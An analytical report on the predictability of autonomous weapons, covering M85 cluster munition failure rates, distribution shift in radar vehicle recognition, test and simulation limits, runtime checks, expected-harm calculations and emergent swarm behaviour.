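During negotiations on the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, some governments proposed allowing submunitions that failed less than 1% of the time, and the M85 was their best example. The convention, which has 112 states parties, prohibits cluster munitions and exempts certain weapons based on their design rather than their failure rate. The criteria include how many submunitions a weapon carries, how heavy they are and whether each can detect and engage a single target.

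### The M85 in Norway and Lebanon

British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Later tests in Norway gave 2.3% for British stocks and 2.04% for Norwegian ones. Norway's limit was 1%, so its defence minister ordered a larger trial.

In 2006 the testers fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 bomblets, at a flat field of sand and gravel. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded each explosion, and bomb disposal teams searched for unexploded bomblets. They found 104, which gave the published average failure rate of 1.11%. Even this trial was too small to show whether the true rate was above or below 1%. If the bomblets failed independently, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.9% to 1.3%. But each shell held 49 bomblets, whose failures may be related, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

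Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in the same year but did not publish how many or where, so King and colleagues had to work out how many had landed at each site. Deminers searched the surface and the soil for duds, while researchers counted the empty shells and the base parts that shells shed in flight. The researchers allowed 49 bomblets for each shell that had opened normally, and they obtained firm figures for three sites.

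| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly because they wanted to judge the bomblet alone. At CBU 601 Alpha, this excluded three shells and 43 duds. Including them would have made the site's failure rate 25%, which is closer to what residents faced.

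The sample consists of at most eight shells. Deminers knew about the sites only because someone had reported duds there, so a strike that left none could not have entered the study. At another site, which deminers had not yet fully searched, the Mines Advisory Group estimated a failure rate of only 1.5 to 3%. The 10% figure therefore cannot be taken as the average for every M85 fired into Lebanon, and King and colleagues do not present it as one.

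Even allowing for selection, however, the claimed 1% failure rate is hardly plausible. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as the shell at CBU 601 Alpha did. At least some shells must have had a much higher failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, was campaigning for a ban, but one of the three authors was chief scientist at the Norwegian defence ministry's main research body.

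It is less clear why the results differed so much. The Lebanese ground was mostly hard, the gun crews were professional and the bomblets were only a few years older than those in the trial. But the trial had hardly tested the backup, a self-destruct mechanism. Impact fuses worked so well on gravel that the backup was needed in only 35 bomblets, and it worked in 26. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuse and the backup had failed. In the Norwegian trial, only 9 of the 104 duds were fully armed.

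Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re Release*, published with a new edition of the study, rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. A study of one bomblet, the M85, cannot show that no design could achieve that rate. The notice's other argument does not depend on the M85. Even if only 1% of the roughly four million bomblets fired into southern Lebanon had failed, about 40,000 duds would have remained.

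### Could reliability cover everything?

Perhaps predictability is only reliability with the conditions fully specified. Suppose a seeker fails on 20% of its missions. If the failures are random, the user cannot foresee them. But if it fails whenever it rains and never otherwise, testers who record the weather can replace the overall reliability of 80% with 100% in dry weather and 0% in rain. A user who checks the weather can then predict whether the seeker will fail. Testers could also record the terrain, the types of radar and the presence of civilians, and widen the function to "destroys a military radar without harming a civilian". On this view, a complete enough reliability table would contain everything the user needs to foresee.

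Much of this is right. More detailed conditions improve forecasts, and under the wider definition of the function, the strike on the weather radar would count as a failure. Engineers can treat any outcome as a function and give it a probability, as long as the outcome either happens or does not.

The table would be impossible to fill in, though. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and at 299 trials without a failure for each, testers would need more than 300,000 trials to support a failure rate "below 1%" for every combination. They would need fewer if each condition had a separate effect, but conditions interact. For example, soft ground matters more to a bomblet with a poor self-destruct mechanism, because more bomblets have to rely on that mechanism. King and colleagues describe the possible combinations as almost limitless, even for a bomblet whose only task is to explode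 when it lands. In combat, an enemy can also invent a decoy that testers had not listed.

Even a complete table would help the user only if she knew which row applied to her mission. When she activates the weapon, she does not know which radar it will find or who will be next to that radar. If the table included those facts among its conditions, its figures might come close to 0% or 100%, but she would have to predict the conditions instead of the strike. She could average the figures over the conditions she considers likely. If her estimates were sound, she might forecast the results of 1,000 missions well, but she still would not know what will happen on the one she is about to order.

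A failure rate also leaves out which failure will occur and what it will do. Suppose two loitering munitions each fail once in 100 flights, but one fails by losing power and dropping into the sea, and the other by attacking the nearest source of radio signals. The difference would matter to any commander, even though the two weapons are equally reliable.

Safety engineers handle this by listing the ways a system can fail, estimating the probability p and the harm h of each, and adding up the products p × h. *Measuring Reliability* tells developers to ask how a system responds when it fails and what the worst case would be. Counting failures cannot answer those questions, and the engineers' sum includes only failures that someone has thought to list. The Norwegian scientists knew the M85's fuse well and still did not expect an unarmed dud to explode in a cement mixer.

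## Technical predictability: whether test performance carries over to use

The M85 had low technical predictability at the Lebanese sites researchers studied, because it failed far more often there than expected from the Norwegian trial.

This problem can be worse in a weapon that relies on learned software. Engineers who know how a fuse works can guess that mud might affect it, and then test it in mud. But they often don't know which features of a picture an image recogniser's output depends on, so they may not know which conditions to vary in tests.

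### Why a test score holds only for similar data

Suppose developers want software that sorts aerial photographs of vehicles into military and civilian. They label 10,000 photographs, set 2,000 aside and train a model on the other 8,000. Training picks up any pattern that helps tell the two apart, whether the outline of a gun barrel or the colour of the ground. The finished model correctly classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs set aside, so the developers report an accuracy of 95%.

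The model was not trained on those 2,000 photographs, so its score shows that it did more than memorise. But the photographs come from the same flights, cameras and season as the 8,000 used for training, so an accidental pattern in one set will usually appear in the other. A model that relied on the mud under parked military vehicles, like the recogniser described earlier, could therefore do very well on the test.

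The score is also an average over different kinds of picture. If P(x) is the share of test pictures of kind x, and a(x) is the model's accuracy on that kind, the test score estimates the sum of P(x) × a(x) over all kinds. In use, the shares are Q(x), so the accuracy is the sum of Q(x) × a(x). A good test score is evidence of good accuracy in use only if Q is close to P.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it meets in use. The proportions of different kinds of pictures may change, or the system may meet a kind that the test set did not contain, in which case the test provides no evidence about a(x). The correct answer can also change while the picture stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of an enemy that starts to move soldiers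 and equipment in school buses. A model trained to label school buses as civilian would still label them as civilian.

### The same software with a different mix

A change in the proportions of easy and hard cases can substantially reduce accuracy by itself. For example, a hypothetical classifier correctly identifies 98% of vehicles in clear view and 70% of vehicles partly hidden by trees or walls. In the test set, 90% of the vehicles are in clear view and 10% are partly hidden, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%. In the field, only 40% are in clear view and 60% are partly hidden, so its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 70% = 81.2%.

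The software has not changed, and its accuracy on each kind of vehicle is the same as before, but its overall error rate has risen from 4.8% to 18.8%.

If the testers publish only the 95.2%, an officer cannot foresee this. If they publish both underlying figures, she can calculate the accuracy as 98 − 28q per cent, where q is the share of vehicles that are partly hidden. She still has to estimate q before the mission and assume that the 70% applies to the partly hidden vehicles she will encounter. It may not apply if the testers hid vehicles behind trees and the enemy uses camouflage nets.

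### Forecasting individual failures

Even a correct average does not show which individual outputs will be wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate outcomes such as a system's success or safety, including in individual cases. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One gets worse as roads become more winding and another as fog thickens, so anyone who knows the route or the weather can forecast their failures quite well. For two others, failure depends on both factors together. The last two fail in patterns so irregular that simple forecasting methods hardly help.

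The formal version scores forecasts. Before each case, a forecaster states a probability p̂ that the system will be right. Afterwards, v is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the forecaster receives a penalty, for example (p̂ − v)², known as the Brier score. The system's unpredictability is the average penalty of the best available forecaster:

Q = min E[(p̂ − v)²]

(This Q is a single number, unrelated to the shares Q(x) above.) The minimum runs over a specified set of forecasters, because a forecaster with more information or computing power may do better. A score of zero means the forecaster foresaw every success and failure.

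A hypothetical recognition system, A, fails at random on 10% of missions. The best possible forecast is a 90% chance of success every time. The squared-error penalty is 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for each failure, which averages 0.09. A second system, B, fails on 20% of missions, but it fails whenever there is fog and never otherwise. A forecaster who checks the weather can be right every time, so the penalty is zero.

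B is less reliable than A but more predictable. Users can avoid all of B's failures by keeping it out of fog, but they have no way to avoid A's next failure. However, keeping B out of fog means grounding it for a fifth of the missions, and fog may still roll in after launch.

The comparison depends on what the forecaster knows and how regular the pattern is. Without a weather report, the best forecast for B is an 80% chance of success on every mission, and the penalty rises to 0.16, which is worse than A's. If there were fog on 40% of missions and B failed on half of those, its failure rate would still be 20%, but a forecaster with a weather report would average a penalty of 0.10. That is slightly worse than A's, although staying out of fog would still prevent every failure.

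A low score does not make a system worth using either, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore defines a "validity envelope" as the largest range of conditions in which both the system succeeds often enough and the forecasts are accurate enough. B's envelope could be every mission without fog. If a commander requires 95% success, A has no envelope.

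Technical predictability is different from being able to predict each case. If A's failures are random, it will fail 10% of the time in trials and in any war, so its test score carries over even though nobody can foresee a single failure. B's record in each condition carries over, but its overall score does not, because that score depends on how often there is fog. In a valley with fog on 60% of missions, B would fail 60% of the time.

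### Radar images from new places

Synthetic aperture radar builds pictures of the ground from radio echoes, by day or night and in any weather. Researchers have spent decades developing software to recognise vehicles in these pictures. For more than 25 years, they have tested it mainly on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. The standard test uses training images taken at a downward angle of 17° and test images taken at 15°, and modern networks score about 99% on it. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) also uses harder versions, with test images at 30° and 45°.

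Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much vehicle recognition scores depend on the vehicle itself. Shaya blanked out the centre of every MSTAR image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still identified the correct vehicle in 73.3% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground evidently differs between vehicle types, and does so in the same way in the training and test images. The reason is uncertain because the details of how the images were collected are not public.

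Radar specialists have long known that image classifiers can rely on a vehicle's surroundings. Shaya traces the warning to papers by Schumacher and colleagues in 2004 and 2005. Belloni and colleagues later removed the surroundings from the images given to a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they instead hid the vehicle and kept the surroundings, accuracy fell to 27%.

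*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger and more varied dataset, partly because good results under MSTAR's ideal conditions did not show that the problem was solved. The dataset contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken by a drone in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. In one official test, developers train models on the two open scenes and test them on the three cluttered ones. Shaya ran this test with whole images and with parts of them blanked out.

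| What the network received | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network that received whole images lost 74 percentage points of accuracy when the scene changed. Guessing would achieve 2.5%. The network did better on new scenes when it received less of the background, so what it had learned about the ground was causing errors there.

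The background accounts for only part of the drop. Cutting most of it out recovered 8 of the 74 points. However, the "vehicle only" images still contained a good deal of ground, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45. The 96.8% may also overstate how well the network performs, because it comes from images that Shaya set aside from the training set, and images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates.

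The study is a single-author preprint and uses one main type of network, but other networks have done about as badly on the same test, with published scores between 12.9% and 33.6%. The test involved telling 40 types apart, including 13 kinds of car, whereas a weapon may need only to distinguish a tank from a lorry. The results therefore don't show that a radar-guided weapon would be right only a quarter of the time in a new place. They do show that a score of 97% in familiar surroundings is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

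Two networks with equal test scores can also depend on different information, and a purchaser who compared only those scores would miss the difference. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and Shaya's main network both scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR images. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and Shaya's network 73.3%, so SARATR-X could extract more information from the ground.

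### Unfamiliar angles and missing vehicles

Shaya also varied the angle from which the radar looked down, keeping the amount of training data fixed at 230 images per vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% on new images from that angle. The average fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

A user normally knows the angle of her own radar, so she could expect from this pattern that results will worsen as the gap widens. Her forecast would be rough, because accuracy ranged from 37% to 73% among the tests with a 15° gap. Training on more angles without adding images did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% on images taken at 45°, but one trained on the same number of images, divided between 15° and 30°, scored 63.9% because it had fewer examples close to 45°. The result might be different with more data overall.

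Another experiment imitated a military reference library with gaps. Thirty vehicle types had training images at both 15° and 60°, and the other ten had them only at 15°. When tested on images taken at 60°, the network identified the thirty types correctly 68.6% of the time and the ten only 9.0% of the time. When none of the forty types had training images at 60°, it identified the ten correctly 22.4% of the time, so adding 60° images for most types made the results worse for the rest. With those images added, the network assigned 89.5% of the ten types' 60° images to one of the other thirty types, perhaps because it had learned to associate the look of a 60° image with those thirty.

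A tester who used only the well-covered vehicles would report about 69% and find nothing wrong. In a war, the vehicles missing from an army's library could include ambulances. Shaya calls the resulting errors "confident", but the experiment counted the labels the network chose and did not report its confidence in them. The network also could not answer "none of these". Kuntz recommends giving such software an "other" category, which might prevent some of these errors if developers can train the software to recognise objects it was not trained on.

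### Seasons, learning and deception

The surroundings can change without anyone intending to mislead the software. Kuntz describes a model that learns to find Russian units from photographs of their winter exercises. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves, and the Russians now use good camouflage, which they had neglected during the exercises. Businesses call such changes drift. They can measure how far new data differ from the training data, and some replace the oldest data on a schedule. Kuntz wants the armed forces to borrow these methods. But unlike a retailer, which finds out within days whether its sales forecasts were right, an army may never learn what a destroyed vehicle was.

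She also suggests training on several kinds of sensor data at once. Something that looks like a Russian tank, contains the same metals and gives off the same heat is probably a Russian tank in any season. This could make recognition much more robust, but in a war where both sides use Russian tanks, the model could identify every vehicle correctly and still direct fire at friendly ones.

Test results are also harder to apply to later use when software keeps learning after activation, because the system itself changes. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, calls test results for such software only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a ploughed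 field. Software can also lose nearly everything it learned in its original training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A force could limit the problem of changing software by freezing it before each mission and retesting it after each update, but the software would then adapt more slowly.

The Department of Defense says that this kind of learning is not yet widespread but sees why it could be attractive. In battle, an adaptive system might have an advantage over a static one that responds predictably to the enemy's actions. Predictability helps the user, but it also helps an enemy who can forecast the weapon's behaviour and exploit it.

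Deliberate deception differs from drift because the enemy chooses the conditions. In the invented example of the partly hidden vehicles, bad luck might make 60% of them hard to recognise, but an enemy who knew the weakness would hide all of them and reduce accuracy to 70%. Against such an enemy, accuracy in the worst condition matters more than average accuracy.

Adversarial inputs are pictures, signals or objects that somebody has altered to make a model misclassify them. A person might hardly notice the alteration or might think it irrelevant. The Department of Defense gives a hypothetical case of a vehicle that stops for anything in a certain shade of red, because its vision software learned to recognise stop signs by their colour and not their shape. Anyone who discovered this could stop the vehicle by painting something that shade. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025),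 a survey of radar recognition, lists adversarial changes and electronic jamming among the interference that a system should withstand. An enemy might also tamper with the training data, which Kuntz calls poisoning.

Rule-based weapons can be deceived too. A decoy transmitter on the right frequency will reliably attract a simple anti-radar seeker. But the seeker's designers can work out from its rule what would deceive it, whereas developers of a learned model have to search for its weaknesses by experiment while the enemy does the same.

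### What testing can cover

Testers cannot try every combination of factors that might affect an autonomous system. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces among these factors, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

The number of combinations does not by itself rule out statistical testing. The 3/n rule holds however many exist, provided that testers draw their cases at random from the conditions of use, just as pollsters can survey a population without interviewing everyone. But a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, concludes that statistical sampling will not solve the problem (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*). Testers would need to know which situations a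 weapon will meet in war and how often it will meet each one, and that distribution is likely to be unknown, even without an adversary.

Testers can instead choose their cases deliberately. The Department of Defense advises them to identify the factors most likely to matter, vary several at once in a planned pattern, and use each round of results to select the next, an approach it calls scientific test and analysis techniques. Planning 500 trials this way yields far more information than repeating one condition 500 times. The approach works best when performance changes smoothly between tested conditions. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that complex autonomous systems behave so smoothly, and do not think such methods can guarantee adequate coverage.

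These positions are compatible because the guidebook promises efficient testing, not a guarantee. Sparrow and colleagues accept that ordinary methods are adequate for simple systems, such as anti-lock brakes that respond to a threshold in one easily understood sensor. A pressure-fused mine is simple in the same way. Their warning applies to systems that combine many sensor readings and build their own picture of their surroundings.

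Even data collected for variety omit many conditions. *ATRNet-STAR* took a year and a half to produce and covers five scenes, four angles and two radar bands. Most of its images come from dry nights with a light wind.

Sparrow and colleagues point out that systems with the same design and training may also fail in the same way at the same time. If 100 soldiers each misidentify 1% of vehicles, their errors will mostly be scattered, and a comrade may notice them. But 100 drones running the same recognition software may all be wrong at once if the enemy adopts a new paint scheme. Either outcome could follow a test campaign that found a 1% error rate overall.

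Sparrow and colleagues recommend an assurance argument, a structured case that combines all the available evidence, for claims that trials alone cannot establish. Armed forces already rely on such arguments for explosives, where the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure may be one in a million, too low to demonstrate through trials. Arguments about explosives can draw on well-established physics, but the Department of Defense notes that a learned component may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its outputs. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to record what happens inside the software, so they can tell whether an error began with a faulty sensor, a misidentified object or a bad choice of action.

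### Simulation

Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable. Testers can run the weapon's actual software in computer-generated surroundings, repeat a scenario such as a crowd walking past a target thousands of times with small changes, and try situations that would be too dangerous on a range. This is a good way to find failures that testers can then reproduce in a few live trials.

Using simulation to show that failures are rare is harder. A simulation contains only the kinds of variation its programmers included, and they may leave out the feature the recogniser responds to. A network that identifies vehicles by patches of ground in real radar images might learn a different accidental pattern when trained on simulated images.

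The Department of Defense advises testers to compare both the averages and the variation of simulated results with those of live results. It regards simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. The comparison can confirm that a simulation is accurate only in conditions for which live results exist, although the main appeal of simulation is that it can cover other conditions. Real data on how an enemy will behave are particularly scarce because enemies conceal their plans and mislead observers.

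### Predicting accuracy in the next operation

Kuntz distinguishes a model's accuracy from its robustness, which is close to technical predictability. Soldiers in the field need to know whether a model will be accurate at a specific function, in a particular place, on a particular day. Senior commanders need to know whether a model is robust, meaning that it worked in the past and will also work in a future operation whose details nobody has settled yet. Recent trials in similar surroundings can partly answer the soldiers' question, but answering the commanders' question requires forecasting how far accuracy will fall as conditions change.

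Kuntz thinks the US Defense Department lacks the tools to make that forecast. She finds excellent measures in some programmes but no sign of department-wide ones. She argues that without department-wide measures, commanders cannot responsibly estimate the military effect of sensitive uses of AI, such as networks that find and fire at targets, or judge whether those uses would comply with the law of war. She attributes AI errors to flaws in the training data, the type of algorithm and how users interpret its results, so the tools would have to address all three.

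Her conclusion rests on public information, and classified work could be more advanced. She reached it despite thinking that the United States urgently needs AI-enabled firing networks, possibly autonomous ones, and opposing new legal prohibitions. The department's guidebook, published three months after her report, gives extensive practical advice on gathering evidence, but it also lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the difficulties that remain. It describes a hypothetical system that commanders want for an imminent operation, although the system has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways. Using it might save lives, but the guidebook leaves open whether commanders could use it ethically.

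### Checks during operation

If testers cannot predict every condition in advance, the weapon can at least check whether it is in a condition they have tested. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance, which generally means separate software that monitors a system while it operates and restricts it, or switches it to a safer behaviour, when it leaves approved limits. For example, System B could carry a visibility sensor that prevents it from attacking in fog.

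Shaya proposes a similar check for radar recognition. Before anyone accepts an identification, the system would compare the image's angle with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle, and send the image to a human analyst if the gap was large. The check needs no improvement in the network, because the radar already records its angle. It would have flagged the experiment's 60° images of vehicles known only from 15°, as long as the true vehicle was among the candidates.

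Such a rule works for conditions that someone has identified as important and a sensor can measure, but no sensor can measure whether the enemy has begun to use school buses. A more general check would compare each new image with the training data and reject any that differed too much. It would need a way to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't, and an enemy could design a decoy that resembled the training data. If developers train the check on the same data as the recogniser, it may also fail on the same images.

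A check also needs a safe response to trigger. A loitering munition that has not yet attacked can circle, return or crash in an empty area, if there is one. A ship's gun that does not fire at an unfamiliar missile leaves the crew unprotected. Passing the image to an analyst takes time and requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. Strict limits will also stop the weapon from carrying out many missions that it could have completed correctly, and a commander under pressure may order the limits loosened just when the surroundings least resemble the test range.

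## Operational predictability: what the weapon will do and whom it will affect

A commander doesn't know where a loitering munition will be in twenty minutes, even if it has every check that engineers can devise. A weapon that performs in war exactly as it did in trials still has to respond to things that nobody has seen yet. Its user may want to forecast its actions, such as its route, search order and time of attack, as well as its effects on the people and objects around it.

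### A drone in a cave

An operator might send a drone to find its own way through a cave because she does not know what the cave looks like inside. She cannot predict whether the drone will turn left or right at the first fork, or how often it will double back. Testing the drone further would not help, because she lacks information about the cave.

If the drone only takes pictures and the cave is empty, it doesn't matter that she can't tell which way it will turn at the fork, because she gets a map either way. But if the drone carries explosives and attacks anyone whose body heat matches its target profile, the turn it takes may determine who dies.

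Freedom to adapt makes the drone's actions harder to foresee, but it can make the mission more likely to succeed. Suppose five passages lead to a chamber at the back of the cave, and each has an independent 30% chance of being blocked. A drone ordered to take the first passage will reach the chamber 70% of the time, and the operator knows its route exactly. A drone that can choose any open passage will fail only if all five are blocked, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, so it will succeed about 99.8% of the time. But if it chooses the widest open passage and the operator knows nothing about the passages' widths, her best guess about its route will be right about one time in five.

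Armed forces want operational flexibility. Narang (2026), in a monograph on drone technology for the Indian military, writes that drones at the highest level of autonomy plan and execute missions independently, which gives a force more of this flexibility.

Not knowing how a weapon will complete its task is acceptable only if the definition of success includes everything the user cares about. Suppose an armed drone can reach a chamber through any of five passages, and a family is sheltering in the fourth. If the drone kills them on its way to the chamber, it has still succeeded by a definition that only requires it to get there. The operator can't predict which passage the drone will use, but she could guard against this by checking all five before launch. That works because the options are few and fixed, so it may not work for software that changes its own settings after activation. *Technical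 Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that such systems could move outside the limits people set for them and take actions nobody foresaw.

### The same weapon in two places

Surroundings can change a weapon's effects even when the weapon itself stays the same. Consider an anti-radar weapon that attacks everything that fits its target profile. Some civilian transmitters fit it too. Assume that they switch on at random, at an average rate λ of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour, and that the weapon finds and attacks every one. (All the numbers in this calculation are invented.)

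If the weapon covers an area A for a time T, the expected number of wrong attacks is

m = λ × A × T

To get the probability of at least one wrong attack, divide the mission into n tiny slices of area and time. Each slice has a probability of m/n of containing a wrong target, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − m/n)^n. As the slices get smaller, this approaches e^(−m), and the probability of at least one wrong attack is

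P = 1 − e^(−m)

Reducing the area from 100 to 10 square kilometres and the time from 2 hours to half an hour lowers m from 0.4 to 0.01 and P from about 33% to about 1%. The seeker, software and target profile are identical in both cases, so the commander could not determine which figure applies from tests of the weapon alone.

The risk from small missions accumulates, however. The large mission covers 200 square-kilometre-hours and the small one covers 5, so forty small missions together carry the same 33% risk as one large one. A force that imposes tight limits but launches forty times as often makes each launch safer without reducing the total number of wrong attacks it should expect.

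Limits on area and time also reduce the number of correct attacks. If enemy radars switch on 0.008 times per square kilometre per hour, the large mission should produce 1.6 correct attacks and 0.4 wrong ones, and the small mission should produce 0.04 correct attacks and 0.01 wrong ones. One attack in five is wrong in both cases. Smaller areas and shorter times improve that proportion only if the commander uses them to pick a place and time with more enemy radars per civilian transmitter. For instance, she might know that an enemy battery is on a particular headland, far from the nearest airport.

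### Where the calculation fails

The formula treats wrong targets as independent, but civilians often travel together. Suppose they come in groups of ten vehicles, and the groups appear at a tenth of the original rate. The large mission still has an expected 0.4 wrong attacks, but the probability of any wrong attack falls from 33% to about 4%. If one occurs, the weapon attacks all ten vehicles in the group. A commander who looked only at the probability would think the grouped traffic much safer.

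Some objects that the weapon could attack by mistake are in the search area from the start. A civilian radar that transmits all day, for example, will attract the weapon soon after it arrives, whether the weapon stays for half an hour or two hours. Shortening the search hardly reduces this risk, but redrawing the search area to exclude the radar eliminates it.

A single-use munition can attack only once. If it hits an enemy radar first, it cannot attack a civilian transmitter that switches on later. With the rates above, the probability that the munition attacks a wrong target in the large mission is therefore about 17%, not 33%.

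The formula also has no term for civilians near a correct target, so an attack on an enemy radar counts as correct even if the radar stands next to a clinic. It does not account for a target that is correct at launch but wrong by the time of the strike. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that stops being a military objective once the enemy soldiers using it leave.

Adversaries are the hardest problem for the model because they do not act at random. An enemy who knows the radio-frequency signature the weapon targets can place ten cheap transmitters around a hospital. The average rate in peacetime, or even last week, does not predict how many transmitters there will be tomorrow. The 33% figure is therefore useful for comparing missions under stated assumptions, but treating it as a measured risk would be dangerous.

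### What makes effects harder to foresee

The ICRC's 2019 report says that limits on an autonomous system's task, environment, duration and area can make the consequences of using it more predictable. Its 2026 paper says that predictability also depends on the enemy's countermeasures and on unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. The calculation helps show why each of these factors matters.

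The task affects λ because the task determines the target profile. Few civilian objects fit the profile of an incoming missile, but many fit the profile of a lorry carrying soldiers.

The environment also affects λ. The same lorry profile would cause few wrong attacks on a closed military road and many on a motorway. In a complex environment, the user may also not know which rate to use. An estimate based on surveillance might still hold after a week in an empty desert, but in a city it could be out of date within hours.

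Duration and area affect the result through T and A, but increasing them also makes the estimate of λ less trustworthy. A commander may have a good idea of the traffic on one road for the next ten minutes, but if her weapon searches a whole district until evening, she needs to forecast road closures, markets and people's decisions to flee. Boulanin and colleagues note that the gap between activation and attack may be hours, days, weeks or months. They expect longer gaps and larger areas to generally make the consequences less predictable, though this also depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

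The number of weapons also affects predictability. If each searches its own area, ten weapons cover ten times as much ground as one. If they respond to one another, the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of weapons. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. The user can test her own drones together, but not with the enemy's, whose software she has never seen.

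The adversary can affect all of these factors at once by setting decoys, moving among civilians or jamming the link a supervisor would use to call off an attack. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than autonomous systems are in peacetime, partly because peacetime systems face less deliberate interference. A self-driving car, for example, has to deal with careless drivers but rarely with armed forces trying to confuse it.

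### Emergent behaviour in swarms

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves. Each machine follows its own rules and responds to its neighbours, and the group may do something that is not in any single machine's rules. Researchers call this emergent behaviour. UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2023) discusses it together with unintended interactions.

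In a simple, well-known physics simulation, published in 1995 as *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, Tamás Vicsek and four colleagues modelled particles that all moved at the same constant speed. At each step, every particle took the average direction of the particles within a fixed distance of it, plus a random error. No particle led the others, and the rules did not favour any direction.

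The result depended on how crowded the particles were and how large the errors were. With small errors, 300 particles spread over a large square formed separate groups that moved in different directions. When the researchers put the same number into a square a fifth as wide, again with small errors, all of them came to move in roughly the same direction. Large errors prevented this. Someone who studied one particle by itself would have seen only an object making small random turns, and could not have learned from it that the crowd would move together.

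The simulation also shows that emergent behaviour can be partly predictable. Once researchers know the pattern, they can forecast that a dense group with small errors will align, but not which direction it will take from the rules alone. Similarly, a commander with an armed swarm could be confident that her drones will converge on something but unsure what.

In a swarm of ten drones, each might search wherever a neighbour has reported a target. This rule is sensible because military vehicles often travel together. But if one drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the other nine fly to a road full of buses, where they may make the same mistake. Ten drones searching separately might have made one mistake between them. Because the swarm's mistakes cluster, multiplying one drone's error rate by ten would give a misleading picture of the risk.

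Vicsek's particles had no sensors, weapons or enemy, so the simulation cannot show how often an armed swarm would do this. The ICRC says complex swarms may exhibit emergent behaviour, but cites no experiment. It argues that people could predict the swarms' performance only as probability distributions that depend on the conditions they expect, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. It concludes that "such machine learning-based" weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

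That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Gunners also use probability distributions to predict where shells will land, and nobody considers a howitzer unpredictable for that reason alone. Predictability depends on whether the commander knows the distribution and whether it is narrow enough for the place where she wants to use the weapon. The ICRC's reference to machine learning also confuses uncertainty from learning with uncertainty from emergent behaviour. Vicsek's particles showed emergent behaviour while following one written rule and learning nothing, so a swarm of rule-based drones could do the same. Learned software could make the swarm harder to predict, but it isn't the cause of the problem.

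### Three types of control

Boulanin and colleagues recommend three types of control measure. Controls on the parameters of use limit the weapon's targets and tasks, where and for how long it operates, and how much damage it can do. They also provide for deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment keep civilians away or confine the weapon to places without civilians. Controls through human–machine interaction let someone supervise the weapon and intervene.

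Two more terms are needed to fit all of these into the calculation. Let s be the share of wrong attacks that a supervisor stops, and h the average civilian harm from each wrong attack that goes ahead. The expected harm from wrong attacks is then

H = λ × A × T × (1 − s) × h

| Type of control | Example | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of use | A profile that fits only warships or incoming missiles | Lowers λ |
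| Parameters of use | A boundary around the search area | Lowers A |
| Parameters of use | A timer that deactivates the weapon | Lowers T |
| Parameters of use | A smaller warhead | Lowers h |
| Environment | Barriers that keep civilian vehicles out | Lowers λ |
| Environment | Moving people away from the area | Lowers h and often λ |
| Human–machine interaction | A supervisor who can cancel an attack | Raises s |

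In the large mission, the probability of a wrong attack was 33%. The commander could cut it to about 4% by reducing the area from 100 square kilometres to 10. Barriers that keep out nine in ten of the wrong targets would have the same effect, as would a supervisor who stops nine in ten of the wrong attacks. If she used all three measures, and they worked independently, the probability would fall to about 0.04%.

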